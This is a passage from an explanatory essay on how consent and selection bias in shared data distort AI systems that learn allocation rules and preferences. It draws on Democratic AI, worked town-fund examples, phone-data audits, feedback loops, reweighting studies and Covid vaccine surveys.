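In its Democratic AI project, the AI company DeepMind built a system that learned an allocation rule from people's choices. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an online investment game for groups of four. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three received an equal amount each, between two and ten. Players chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and an allocation rule determined how much each player got back.

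The researchers tested the AI's rule against three others. The table shows how those three rules would divide the fund if the richest player put in five of her ten coins and each poorer player put in both of his coins. The 11 coins in the fund would grow to 17.6.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richest player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
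| Libertarian | By the number of coins each player put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins each player put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All three rules have drawbacks. Under equal division, players can benefit from other people's contributions without making their own, and the fund shrank from round to round. The libertarian rule preserves the inequality players start with. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players quickly learned to contribute but the richest player did not, which left less to share.

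Training the AI on live players would have been slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players that imitated how people had contributed in about 4,000 earlier sets of game data. For the votes they used a formula. Earlier games had shown that people mostly voted for whichever rule paid them more relative to the coins they started with. If $R_A$ is the sum, over all rounds, of a player's payout under rule A divided by her coins for the round, and $R_B$ is the same for rule B, her chance of voting for A is

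$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

The AI adjusted its rule by trial and error to win as many simulated votes as possible. It ended up paying players mainly according to the share of their own coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of theirs.

New human players then tried the AI's rule and one rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the two most unequal versions of the game, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not a reliable difference. It also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, who had practised for up to an hour and earned money for each vote they received.

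In a further experiment, the researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who voted by the same formula as before but cared only about maximising their own earnings. It learned to pay mostly the poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the richest player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less, and 57.2% of players preferred the original rule. The rule an AI learns therefore depends on how the people in its data behave, as well as on how they vote. If the people who consent to share their data are more cooperative than the public, the AI could learn a rule that works well for them and badly for everyone else. That isn't certain, since the two AIs' rules were about equally popular when all players started with the same amount.

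### Who taught it

Koster and colleagues recruited people in the UK and the US through two crowdsourcing websites and paid them up to £8. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), names the sites as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers recorded no personal information, which protected the players' privacy but prevents anyone from comparing them with the public, even on age or income.

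Some of the people who signed up also went missing. When a player twice failed to respond in time, the game replaced them with a bot that moved at random. According to the preprint, all four players finished in only about half of the blocks of play in the training data. The researchers left the bots' moves out of the model, so the simulated players imitate people who responded in time.

The design did guard against one kind of bias by assigning the rich and poor roles at random. When the researchers asked players about the two rules, the best predictor of a player's vote was which rule they thought would leave them better off. But because the roles were random, having too many poor people on the websites would not have filled the game with poor players. A government that learned from votes on real taxes would lack this protection, because people would vote with their actual incomes in mind.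 Self-interested voting also means that the AI learned partly what benefits people financially and only partly what they consider fair.

Koster and colleagues accept that a system like theirs could favour a majority at a minority's expense. *LLM Economist* (2025) shows how this might look in a simulation with no human voters, in which three AI-controlled workers elect one of themselves to set taxes. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about a quarter worse off. Consent bias adds the risk that the group forming the majority in the data is a minority of the population.

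### Later systems

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this field, that researchers who train an AI on human preferences "must decide which groups to sample". They describe a newer method that drops the hand-picked rival rules. It starts with a random rule, collects people's votes, trains a better rule on simulated copies of those people, and repeats. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by researchers. This method removes the researchers' ideas about what makes a good rule, but makes the outcome depend even more on who takes part. Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that people who know they are training such a system may try to sway it.

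Another successor from 2025 aims for high earnings instead of votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, an AI hands out a shared resource that grows back only if players return some of what they receive. The final version earned players more in total than a simpler rule the researchers devised by studying an earlier version, but players judged the simpler rule fairer and preferred it. Ignoring votes protects the AI from unrepresentative opinions, but unrepresentative behaviour can still affect it because this AI too trained on imitations of real players. The 4,952 participants came from Prolific, again only in the UK and the US. The researchers collected no demographic data and left out the roughly 10% of games in which someone dropped out.

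Some projects from 2026 build an AI agent to represent each person. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses data from volunteers who chose between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presential election. The 67 policies came from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models generally predicted the volunteers' choices better than a rule based on the assumption that people support everything their own side proposes. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 people helped draw up a budget for AI safety by joining a discussion with AI agents, having an agent represent them in one, or giving their views to a single AI. An agent can save a busy person time, but someone who never states a preference has no agent unless the designers build one from the views of people who seem similar.

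These are research projects, and Tacchetti and colleagues describe their field as still largely at the proof-of-concept stage. Nobody has yet shown that consent bias changed a real allocation through a rule learned this way, so any estimate of the size of the danger has to rely on worked examples.

### Ten thousand people and one fund

A hypothetical town of 10,000 people has a $1 million fund for urgent home repairs. An AI learns from residents' data whether they want to help the neediest first or take applications in the order they arrive. Half the residents are young and half are old, and 30% of the young and 60% of the old want the neediest served first. Overall support is 45%, so most residents prefer the order of arrival.

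In Case A, 30% of the young and 90% of the old share their data, whatever their view. In Case B, the sharing rate in both age groups is 90% among people who want to put need first and 60% among the rest.

| | Everyone | Sharers, Case A | Sharers, Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,450 |
| Old people | 5,000 | 4,500 | 3,900 |
| People who want need first | 4,500 | 3,150 | 4,050 |
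| Support for need first | 45% | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Money for the neediest under majority rule | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Money for the neediest if the fund splits in proportion to support | $450,000 | $525,000 | $551,000 |

In both cases, an AI that follows the majority of sharers spends the whole fund in a way that most residents oppose. Splitting the fund in proportion to support does less damage here, but it still misallocates $75,000 in Case A and $101,000 in Case B.

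Splitting the fund proportionally isn't always safer, though, because any error in the estimated support changes the allocation. Under majority rule, an error changes the allocation only if it moves the estimate across 50%. If true support for need first were 30% and the data showed 35%, majority rule would still lead to the right choice, but a proportional split would misdirect $50,000.

Comparing the data with the town's age records would reveal that young people are underrepresented in Case A, where they make up only 25% of sharers. Reweighting can correct this. In Case B they make up 47%, close enough to half that the data would look representative, even though its error is larger than in Case A.

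### When the bias does no harm

In Case A, the young make up a quarter of the data instead of half, so the error is a quarter of the difference in opinion between the age groups, or 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points. If the groups were less than 20 points apart, with the same overall support of 45%, the error would be under five points and the majority's policy would still win. If support were the same in both groups, there would be no error, even with the old three times as likely to share.

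For Case B, write $p$ for true support, $q$ for support among sharers, and $r$ for how many times more likely supporters are to share than opponents. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = r \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $r$ is 90/60 = 1.5, so majority rule picks the wrong policy only if true support lies between $1/(1+r)$, which is 40%, and 50%. If true support were 35%, the same selection would raise the measured figure to about 45%, and the town would still get the policy most people want.

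The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much selection it would take to erase the majorities in the Democratic AI results. The AI's rule won 54.5% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, which would become an even split among the public if people who preferred the AI's rule were 1.2 times as likely to take part as people who didn't. The ratio would have to be about 1.6 for the libertarian rule and nearly 2 for the strict egalitarian rule. In the American time-use survey, people who did volunteer work were about 1.35 times as likely to respond as people who didn't. Selection that strong could reverse the closest of the three votes but not the other two. The comparison is loose, because doing volunteer work differs from preferring a payout rule, and the players' votes depended heavily on the roles they happened to get.

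It is harder to say how often real decisions are close. The broad agreement in Baharav and colleagues' datasets suggests that many won't be. But *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites several studies in which people choosing between kidney patients often disagreed and hesitated, even in controlled experiments. A system that ranks thousands of candidates will also face some near-ties however much people agree, and a small error in the weights could decide them.

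### Counting the wrong people

When sharers and non-sharers agree, the missing people don't distort an average, but they may still distort a count. If 20% of both the young and the old in Case A have a home in urgent need of repair, there are 1,000 such homes in each group, but the data contain only 300 of the young people's and 900 of the old people's. An AI that divided the fund by recorded cases would give the young 25% of the money, although they have half the need.

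The AI errs in this example because it treats people missing from its data as if they had no needs. Nobody disagrees about fairness, and within each age group sharers and non-sharers are equally likely to need help. The AI would get the right answer if it multiplied each group's rate of need by the number of residents in that group, but that requires knowing who is missing.

Location data from phones has this problem. SafeGraph, an American company, collects the locations of about 47 million devices from apps whose users have opted in to tracking, and sells counts of visits to shops, schools and other places. In 2020 it gave away much of this data for research on Covid. The national public health agency used it to study social distancing, and the California governor's office and several cities used it to make policy. SafeGraph checked its own data and called it "well-sampled across demographic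 categories". But for this check, the company guessed people's traits from the neighbourhoods where their phones were at night, then added up the results for the whole country.

In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) checked SafeGraph's phone counts against records of people known to have been present. North Carolina has records of who voted in person on election day in 2018, with their ages and, in most cases, their race. For each of 558 polling places, the researchers took the number of phones SafeGraph recorded that day and subtracted the average for the day before and the day after, to remove people who were there for other reasons. They then divided the result by the number of voters to get each place's coverage.

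Coverage was lower where more of the voters were over 65 (a correlation of −0.14) and where more were non-white (−0.11). Both correlations are weak. To check that the buildings themselves didn't explain them, Coston and colleagues repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays. Both correlations were more negative on election day than on any of those days.

The researchers then worked out what would happen if officials handed out masks in proportion to SafeGraph's counts instead of the true number of voters. They split the polling places into four groups by the age and race of their voters.

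| Polling places | Share by phone data | Share by actual voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, whiter | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

The places with older and less white voters would get over a third less than their share. Checking one trait at a time would miss about half of this shortfall, because older places as a whole get around 18% less than their share, and so do less white places as a whole. Older people and people from some minorities were also at higher risk from Covid, so a shortage of masks would fall on the groups it could harm most.

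Coston and colleagues also considered mobile testing sites, which officials might send to the busiest places. They estimated that for every extra percentage point of voters over 65, the phone data would rank a polling place about five positions too low. Ten extra points would push it down by almost 50 positions out of 558, easily enough to lose a testing site.

No authority is known to have handed out masks this way. The audit covers about a fifth of the state's polling places, since the researchers left out schools and places they couldn't match. SafeGraph's counts were also noisy. Where it recorded 20 extra phones, the real number of voters ranged from about 300 to 2,300. The results describe polling places, so they can't show that an older person was less likely to appear in the data than a younger person at the same polling place.

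The audit also doesn't show how much of the gap is due to consent. In 2019 only 53% of Americans over 65 owned a smartphone, compared with 96% of those under 30, so many older voters had no tracking to agree to. Smartphone ownership hardly differed by race, so differences in which apps people use and whether they allow tracking could explain more of the racial gap. Poor reception in rural areas may also contribute. The cause makes no difference to someone waiting for a mask, but a better consent screen would reduce only the part of the gap that comes from people refusing tracking.

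### How the gap could widen

Both errors could grow with each new version of an AI. If an AI serves people badly because it has little data about them, they may trust it less and withdraw the data it does have, and its next version will serve them worse. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a sampling feedback loop and illustrates it with speech recognition. People with foreign accents stop using software that misunderstands them, so its new training data come mostly from native speakers, and it gets worse at understanding anyone else.

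*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) simulates the process with two groups of 1,000 users. The software is about equally accurate for both at first. In every round, each group loses a share of its users equal to the software's error rate for that group, and 1,000 new users join. By chance, one group shrinks slightly. Because the software is designed to minimize average error, it then becomes more accurate for the larger group and less accurate for the smaller one, and more of the smaller group leave.

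If a group's error rate stays at $e$, its size settles at $1{,}000/e$, where departures match arrivals. A group with a 10% error rate would settle at 10,000 users, and one with a 20% error rate at 5,000. In the simulation, the error rate also rises as a group shrinks, which widens the gap further.

A group can disappear entirely, according to *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019). In this model, designers who try to help by treating groups equally can make the imbalance worse if they equalise something other than what makes people leave. They can choose a better target if they have a good model of why people leave.

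People may also stay away from the start. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models job applicants who must pass an automated screening and then a costly test. For each group, the employer publishes the share of people passing the screening who are qualified. If taking the test costs an applicant 60% of what the job is worth to her, she applies only if that share is at least 60% for her group. When the screening is less accurate for one group, all its members may decide not to apply. Horowitz and colleagues tested their method on real data, but simulated the applicants' decisions.

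The feedback loop doesn't have to keep widening the gap between groups. In a simulation of content recommendations, *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) found that the training data came to represent one group after very few rounds and the other only much later. The second group got poor recommendations in the meantime, but the gap was closing. A loop can also widen the gap slowly. In the town with the repair fund, if a tenth of the young sharers in Case A withdrew each year in protest, the young people's share of the money would fall from 25% to 23% after one year and 21% after two. Most of the harm would still come from the original gap in sharing.

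All of these works model the loop, but none includes observations of people going through every step. England's surge in opt-outs is evidence for one link, from distrust to withdrawal, but there is no sign that worse treatment by an AI caused the surge.

The models may also not apply to consent, because the people in them usually leave the service, which is a natural response to software that doesn't work. Someone who opts out of data sharing can keep using the service, and probably doesn't know that missing data made it worse. If she did know, she might start sharing so that the system would take people like her into account. A company could find out which response is more common by improving its service for a random half of a badly served group and seeing whether fewer people in that half opt out.

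## What can reweighting repair?

Reweighting lets each person who shares data stand in for similar people who don't. That person's weight is 1 divided by the chance that someone with the same known traits shares data. If 30% of young people share their data, each one who does counts as about 3.33 people (1/0.3).

### Repairing Case A

In Case A, 30% of the town's young residents and 90% of its old residents shared their data. Support for helping the neediest first was 52.5% in the shared data, although the true figure was 45%. The weights are 1/0.3 = 3.33 for the young and 1/0.9 = 1.11 for the old.

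| | Young | Old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers | 1,500 | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Weight | 3.33 | 1.11 | |
| Residents they represent | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Sharers who want need first | 450 | 2,700 | 3,150 |
| Residents those sharers represent | 1,500 | 3,000 | 4,500 |

The weighted estimate is 4,500 out of 10,000, or 45%, so majority rule now gives most residents the policy they want. The same weights correct the count of homes in urgent need of repair from 300 to 1,000 among the young and from 900 to 1,000 among the old.

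The cost is some precision. Each young sharer now counts three times as much as each old one, so chance variation among a fairly small number of young people has more influence on the result. Statisticians describe this loss with the effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would be about as precise. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, give a formula for it. If the weights are scaled so that their average is 1, then

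$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + \text{Var}(w)}.$$

In Case A the scaled weights are 2 for the young, who make up a quarter of sharers, and 2/3 for the old. Their variance is 0.25 × (2 − 1)² + 0.75 × (2/3 − 1)² = 1/3, so the 6,000 sharers give as much precision as 6,000 / (4/3) = 4,500 equally weighted people. The margin of error grows from about 1.3 points to 1.5, a small increase compared with the 7.5-point error that reweighting removes. But with only 60 sharers, the margin would grow from about 13 points to 15, and random error could easily be larger than the correction.

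### Where the weights come from

The simplest method is to weight the data to match **population totals**, which doesn't require a model of why people share. The town's records list 5,000 young residents and the data contain 1,500 of them, so each young sharer gets a weight of 5,000/1,500 = 3.33.

Analysts often know the population totals for each trait but not for each combination of traits. They can adjust the weights to match the totals for age, then for housing, then for age again, until both match. This can miss a badly underrepresented combination. Suppose a town has equal numbers of young renters, young owners, old renters and old owners, but the data contain 20 young renters, 80 young owners, 80 old renters and 20 old owners. Half the people in the data are young and half are renters, as in the town, so the method leaves the weights unchanged and young renters still make up 10% of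 the data instead of 25%.

Analysts with detailed records can instead **model the chance of sharing**, predicting it for each person from all their traits together. This is more practical than using separate totals when there are so many traits that most combinations contain hardly anyone. If analysts have no records of non-sharers, they can pool the sharers' data with a reference sample, either a census or a good survey of the target population, and estimate $P$, the chance that a record with particular traits came from the sharers' data. The weight is $(1-P)/P$, the number of people in the reference sample per sharer, among those with the same traits. If the reference sample for Case A had 500 young people and 500 old people, the weights would be 500/1,500 = 0.33 and 500/4,500 = 0.11. These are a tenth of the earlier weights, but an average depends only on the ratio between them.

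A model of who shares may be wrong, so analysts sometimes **combine the weights with a model of the answers**. They predict every resident's answer from known traits, average the predictions over the whole town, and use the weighted sharers to correct the result:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{all residents}} g_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{sharers}} w_i\,(y_i - g_i)\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of residents, $g_i$ is the predicted chance that person $i$ wants need first, $w_i$ is her weight, and $y_i$ is 1 if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't. The table applies the formula to Case A. The wrong model of the answers predicts 50% support in both age groups, and the wrong weights count every sharer as 1.67 people.

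| Model of the answers | Weights | Average prediction | Correction (points) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 45% | 0 | 45% |
| Wrong | Right | 50% | −5 | 45% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50% | +2.5 | 52.5% |

If the predictions are right, the sharers' errors average zero within each age group, so bad weights do no harm. If the weights are right, weighting the sharers' errors gives the predictions' average error across the whole town, and the correction removes it. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. But both rely on the same recorded traits, so both fail if sharing depends on something nobody recorded.

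### Training a preference model with weights

A preference model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts people's choices. Designers can apply the weights by multiplying each person's loss by her weight. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, use the formula

$$\text{total loss} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j} \ell_{ij},$$

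where $N_i$ is the number of comparisons person $i$ made and $\ell_{ij}$ is the model's loss on her $j$th comparison. Dividing by $N_i$ stops people who answer often from dominating.

Sana and colleagues tested this on 1,394 people who had rated chatbots' answers. They simulated a lottery for a citizens' panel of 145 that had to resemble American adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They weighted each person by their chance of being picked, which is higher for people from groups underrepresented among the raters. An AI judge then compared the trained models' answers against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had drawn up.

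The weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons, a small but statistically reliable advantage. A model trained only on the ratings of one 145-person panel, about a tenth of the data, beat the unweighted model in 61.8%. This is odd, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could pick. They may have drawn a lucky panel, or the training may have made poor use of the weights. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the US, fewer than its quotas suggest.

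Reweighting may not have a lasting effect on neural networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, giving one animal up to 256 times as much weight as the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after many passes through the data, the networks labelled about the same share of new pictures as dogs regardless of the weights. Removing some of the cat or dog pictures did have a lasting effect.

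A simple model has to get some training examples wrong, and the weights influence which ones. But a flexible network can get them all right, which leaves no errors to trade off. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain theoretically why the weights' effect fades once a network can separate its training examples perfectly. Roughly, the network's dividing line comes to depend on where the nearest examples lie, not on how much each one counts.

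People's preferences may be harder to fit this way than pictures of cats, because two residents can give opposite answers to the same question. A model that sees only the question can't match both, so the weights still matter. But if every record is a long, unique chat, a large model might memorise them all. When Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of their pictures, the weights still had little effect as long as the network could fit the wrong labels too.

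Designers can preserve some of the effect of weighting by stopping training early or penalising large parameters. When Byrd and Lipton trained a language model, the results for the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas designers usually stop after three or four. Sana and colleagues made only two passes with the full dataset. The advantage of their weighted model also roughly doubled between the smallest and largest models they tried, whereas we would expect it to shrink if the weights had no effect on larger models.

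Standard training can also work without the weights if the model is flexible enough to represent the true pattern, according to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023). In Case A, an AI given residents' ages could learn from the unweighted data that 30% of the young and 60% of the old want need first. It would still have to average those figures over the town's real population to get 45%.

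Designers also have to decide whom the weighted data should represent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training models on people's ratings, treats the choice of target as the central statistical challenge when raters disagree. Weighting the data to match American adults could make a model worse for users in India.

### When weights fail

Reweighting fully removes the bias only if the recorded traits explain the whole link between sharing data and the preference. In the American time-use survey, the recorded traits left most of the gap in volunteering unexplained. In Case B, where the preference itself affects sharing, weighting by age would leave most of the error.

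Analysts also need population figures for the same traits, measured in the same way. A company may know how often its users change their privacy settings, but no census measures how common such people are in the whole country. The source that covers the most people may also lack the traits analysts need. Britain's 2011 census had a response rate of about 95% but no questions about smoking or drinking. The Health Survey for England included both topics, but only about two-thirds of the people approached took part.

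Finally, reweighting requires some people in every group to share their data. If none of the young residents in Case A did, their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. The data would contain only old residents, 60% of whom want need to come first, so the estimate would be 60% whatever weight they were given. True support would be 45% if 30% of the young agreed and 70% if 80% did, but the data would be the same in both cases.

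Having only a few sharers in a group is not much better than having none. If five of the 5,000 young residents shared, each would count as 1,000 people, and if one of them changed her mind, the estimate for the whole town would move by ten points. The 4,505 sharers would provide only as much information as about 20 people, according to the formula for effective sample size. Analysts can cap the largest weights or merge the young with another group, but both bring back some of the bias.

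*Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in search engines. Engineers can give extra weight to clicks on results far down the page, where fewer people look, but if the engine never shows a result, there are no clicks to weight. People who never use a chatbot are missing from its data in the same way. Weighting users to match the national population works only if non-users resemble users with the same traits.

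### Half a million volunteers

UK Biobank, a medical research project, provides a large test of reweighting. Between 2006 and 2010, it invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% took part. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) compared the volunteers with 687,491 people from the 2011 census who met the same age and location criteria. They modelled the chance of taking part from traits such as age, education, health, region and home ownership, including interactions between pairs of these traits.

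| Trait | Census | UK Biobank | UK Biobank, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Owns home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Retired | 24.9% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| University degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| Lives alone | 18.1% | 18.5% | 18.6% |

A health service that planned care from the raw data would provide for fewer than half the people in poor health, but with the weighted data it would provide for about nine in ten. The weights didn't improve the estimate of how many people live alone, which was almost right without them.

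Volunteering also distorted the associations between traits. In the raw data, people born before 1950 were about half a percentage point less likely than younger people to report poor health, while in the census they were about five points more likely. All 21 associations that van Alten and colleagues checked differed from the census. Selection barely changed comparisons between groups in the American volunteering data, but these differences show that the American result doesn't hold everywhere.

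On average, the weights removed 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no traits and 78% in associations between traits with more values, such as years of education. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tested the weights on the same traits they used to build them. When they left both traits in an association out of the weights, the reduction fell from 87% to about 69%. The lower figure is a better guide to how weights might work for traits no census records, such as views on fairness. It may still be too high, since health, work and home ownership are closely related to one another, and views on fairness may be only loosely related to any of them.

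Schoeler and colleagues reweighted UK Biobank using 14 variables from the Health Survey for England, including income, smoking and drinking. They restricted their analysis to people in England who identified as white. On average, the weights removed 91% of the bias in correlations between these variables, but in the worst case they removed only 58%. The average was almost the same (90%) when they calculated weights for people they had not used to fit the model, so overfitting doesn't explain the result.

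Reweighting cost both projects a lot of precision. Van Alten and colleagues estimate that their 491,268 volunteers, once weighted, are as informative as about 157,000 randomly chosen people, or 32% of the original number. In Schoeler and colleagues' genetic analyses the figure was about 36%. Case A kept 75%, because its sharing rates varied much less. The loss is tolerable in UK Biobank, but often not in a study of a few hundred people.

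Who volunteers seems to matter little for some questions. Earlier studies of what predicts death in UK Biobank found little or modest bias, and van Alten and colleagues' weights changed most such results only slightly. The exception was physical activity. Before weighting, people who did none had a death rate 34% higher than people who did more than 7.5 hours a week. After weighting, their death rate was about twice that of the more active group. No census figure exists for this link, so the researchers couldn't check whether the weighted result was closer to the truth.

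Schoeler and colleagues found that weighting changed genetic results more for education, diet and smoking than for cholesterol or blood pressure. Social preferences are probably more like the first group, since they also concern behaviour. Schoeler's and van Alten's teams both warn that some bias may remain because of traits they could not include, and van Alten's team gives personality as an example. Schoeler and colleagues call weighting the "second-best option" after inviting a random sample, but they think it very unlikely that weighting would make the results worse.

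### Learning about people who refuse

Census data can't show whether people who care about privacy have different preferences. Lin's privacy experiment recorded details even from people who refused to share them, so researchers can use it to test corrections for this kind of selection. Lin used the results to simulate a company setting prices for a smartwatch. The best prices averaged $199.05 with everyone's data, but the company would have charged an average of $179.22 if it had used only the data people agreed to share.

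Adding a marker for each refusal to the pricing model raised the average price to $194.26, which removed about three-quarters of the error. It hardly improved the prices for individual customers, because the people who refused varied so much. This correction directly compares people who refuse with people who share, so it isn't reweighting. Lin notes that it reveals the selection only if the company can observe the outcome, such as purchases, for both groups. A chatbot company can't make this comparison if it can't see how people who refuse would divide an inheritance.

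Lin also considered paying a random sample of customers enough that nearly all of them would share. Data from a random 1% of customers would be worth up to $16.65 per detail to the company, compared with $0.27 if it had to buy from everyone, because a pricing model learned from a few customers can apply to all customers. An allocation rule learned from a few people can also apply to everyone, so a small, well-paid random sample might be a good way to learn what the public considers fair, though it would not reveal which individuals outside the sample need help.

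Chen and colleagues propose a method called DiPPS for companies that know nothing about the people who refuse. It asks those people for a single, deliberately unreliable piece of information:

1. The company sorts the sharers' data into clusters of similar records, then sends the sorting model to the devices of people who refused to share.
2. Each device works out which cluster its owner probably belongs to and reports one cluster number, chosen partly at random. At the standard privacy setting, no report is more than about 2.7 times as likely to come from one person as from another.
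3. The company corrects for the randomness and estimates how many of these people belong to each cluster. If a cluster has 300 sharers and 100 people who refused, the chance of sharing is 75% and each sharer in it gets a weight of 1.33.

DiPPS's clusters can reflect people's behaviour as well as their age or region, so if the data included choices about fairness, DiPPS could correct some selection bias that ordinary weights would not.

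DiPPS gave mixed results when Chen and colleagues tested it on records of web visits, credit cards, food purchases and weather. They measured how far the reweighted data were from the data of the people who refused. This distance fell by 35% for food, but by only 10% for credit cards and as little as 4% for weather. Without the randomness added to protect privacy, it would have fallen by 92% for food. In the credit card data, DiPPS slightly improved the estimated averages but made the medians less accurate. Chen and colleagues describe the improvement from DiPPS as often only moderate.

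The researchers simulated refusal in these tests by splitting existing datasets in two and treating one part, such as credit card customers who had defaulted, as the people who refused to share. In real use, some people would decline to send even a randomised number. DiPPS does not account for these people, who may differ most from those who share.

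## What if refusal depends on the preference itself?

In Case B, residents who want the repair fund to help the neediest first are more likely to share their data than people of the same age who prefer first come, first served. Weighting the data by age lowers measured support for helping the neediest first from 55.1% to 54.2%. True support is 45%, so the weights remove less than a tenth of the error, and the AI still follows a policy that most residents oppose.

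### Why weighting by age fails

| | Young | Old | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers | 3,450 | 3,900 | 7,350 |
| Sharers who want need first | 39.1% | 69.2% | 55.1% |
| Non-sharers | 1,550 | 1,100 | 2,650 |
| Non-sharers who want need first | 9.7% | 27.3% | 17.0% |
| Everyone who wants need first | 30% | 60% | 45% |

Weighting gives the young and the old equal influence, so the estimate becomes (39.1 + 69.2) / 2 = 54.2%. But it also uses young sharers to represent young non-sharers, and 39% of young sharers want need to come first, compared with only 10% of young non-sharers. Old sharers represent old non-sharers just as poorly.

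The AI's designers can't see this, because they know only the first two rows of the table and the number of residents of each age. A second town could have exactly the same sharers, but non-sharers who hold the same views as sharers of their own age. True support there would be 54.2%, and the weighted estimate would be right. The two towns would produce identical data, so the designers couldn't work out which town they were in from any statistical test of that data. They need either information from outside the data or an assumption about the non-sharers.

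### The vaccine surveys

Weighting failed in two large American surveys about Covid vaccines in 2021. One recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The other, run by the US Census Bureau, invited people by text message and email and collected about 75,000 every two weeks. Both asked adults whether they had been vaccinated. Unlike most survey answers, these could be checked, because health authorities were counting the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the surveys with that count.

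By May, the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high and the Census Bureau's was 14 points too high. A poll by Axios and Ipsos, with only about 1,000 responses a week, was 4.2 points too high. The small poll's margin of error included the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves, while the big surveys' tiny margins almost never did. Errors in the official count can't explain the gap, because even if that count was off by 5%, the Facebook survey was still at least 14 points too high.

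Better weights would have helped the Facebook survey. Its weights covered age and sex but not education or race, and people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of its weighted sample, compared with 39% of American adults. But the Census Bureau did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that party politics and rural living account for some of the remaining error. Neither big survey included a question about party, and US census agencies aren't allowed to ask about it.

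The small poll did better mainly because of how Ipsos recruits. Ipsos draws its panel from postal addresses and lends tablets and internet access to people who have none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its March waves by age and sex alone, as the Facebook survey did, the wave's error grew by one point, to about two, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high.

This doesn't prove that being vaccinated made people answer. Some other trait, such as trust in public institutions, could have led people both to get vaccinated and to respond. Some respondents may also have falsely reported being vaccinated, which would add to the error without any selection. But an unrecorded trait causes the same problem for an AI as selection on the preference itself, because the designers can't weight by either.

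The surveys also got some comparisons wrong. In March 2021, neither big survey came close to ranking the states correctly by vaccination rate, though the rankings were much better by May. Both also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, because their errors grew over time. In the American volunteering data, by contrast, selection hardly affected the differences between groups.

Other countries had similar problems. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59 and found that 29 differed significantly from the official vaccination rate. Of these, 24 were too high and five too low, so the direction of the error wasn't certain in advance. The typical error was 9.8 points, but only 2.6 points for the eight earliest surveys. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, a survey with about 25,000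 responses a week overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 points, while one with about 2,700 overestimated it by 14.

Small samples can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues looked at three more small or medium-sized online surveys in the US, and two of them missed the official figure.

### How a tiny correlation becomes a large error

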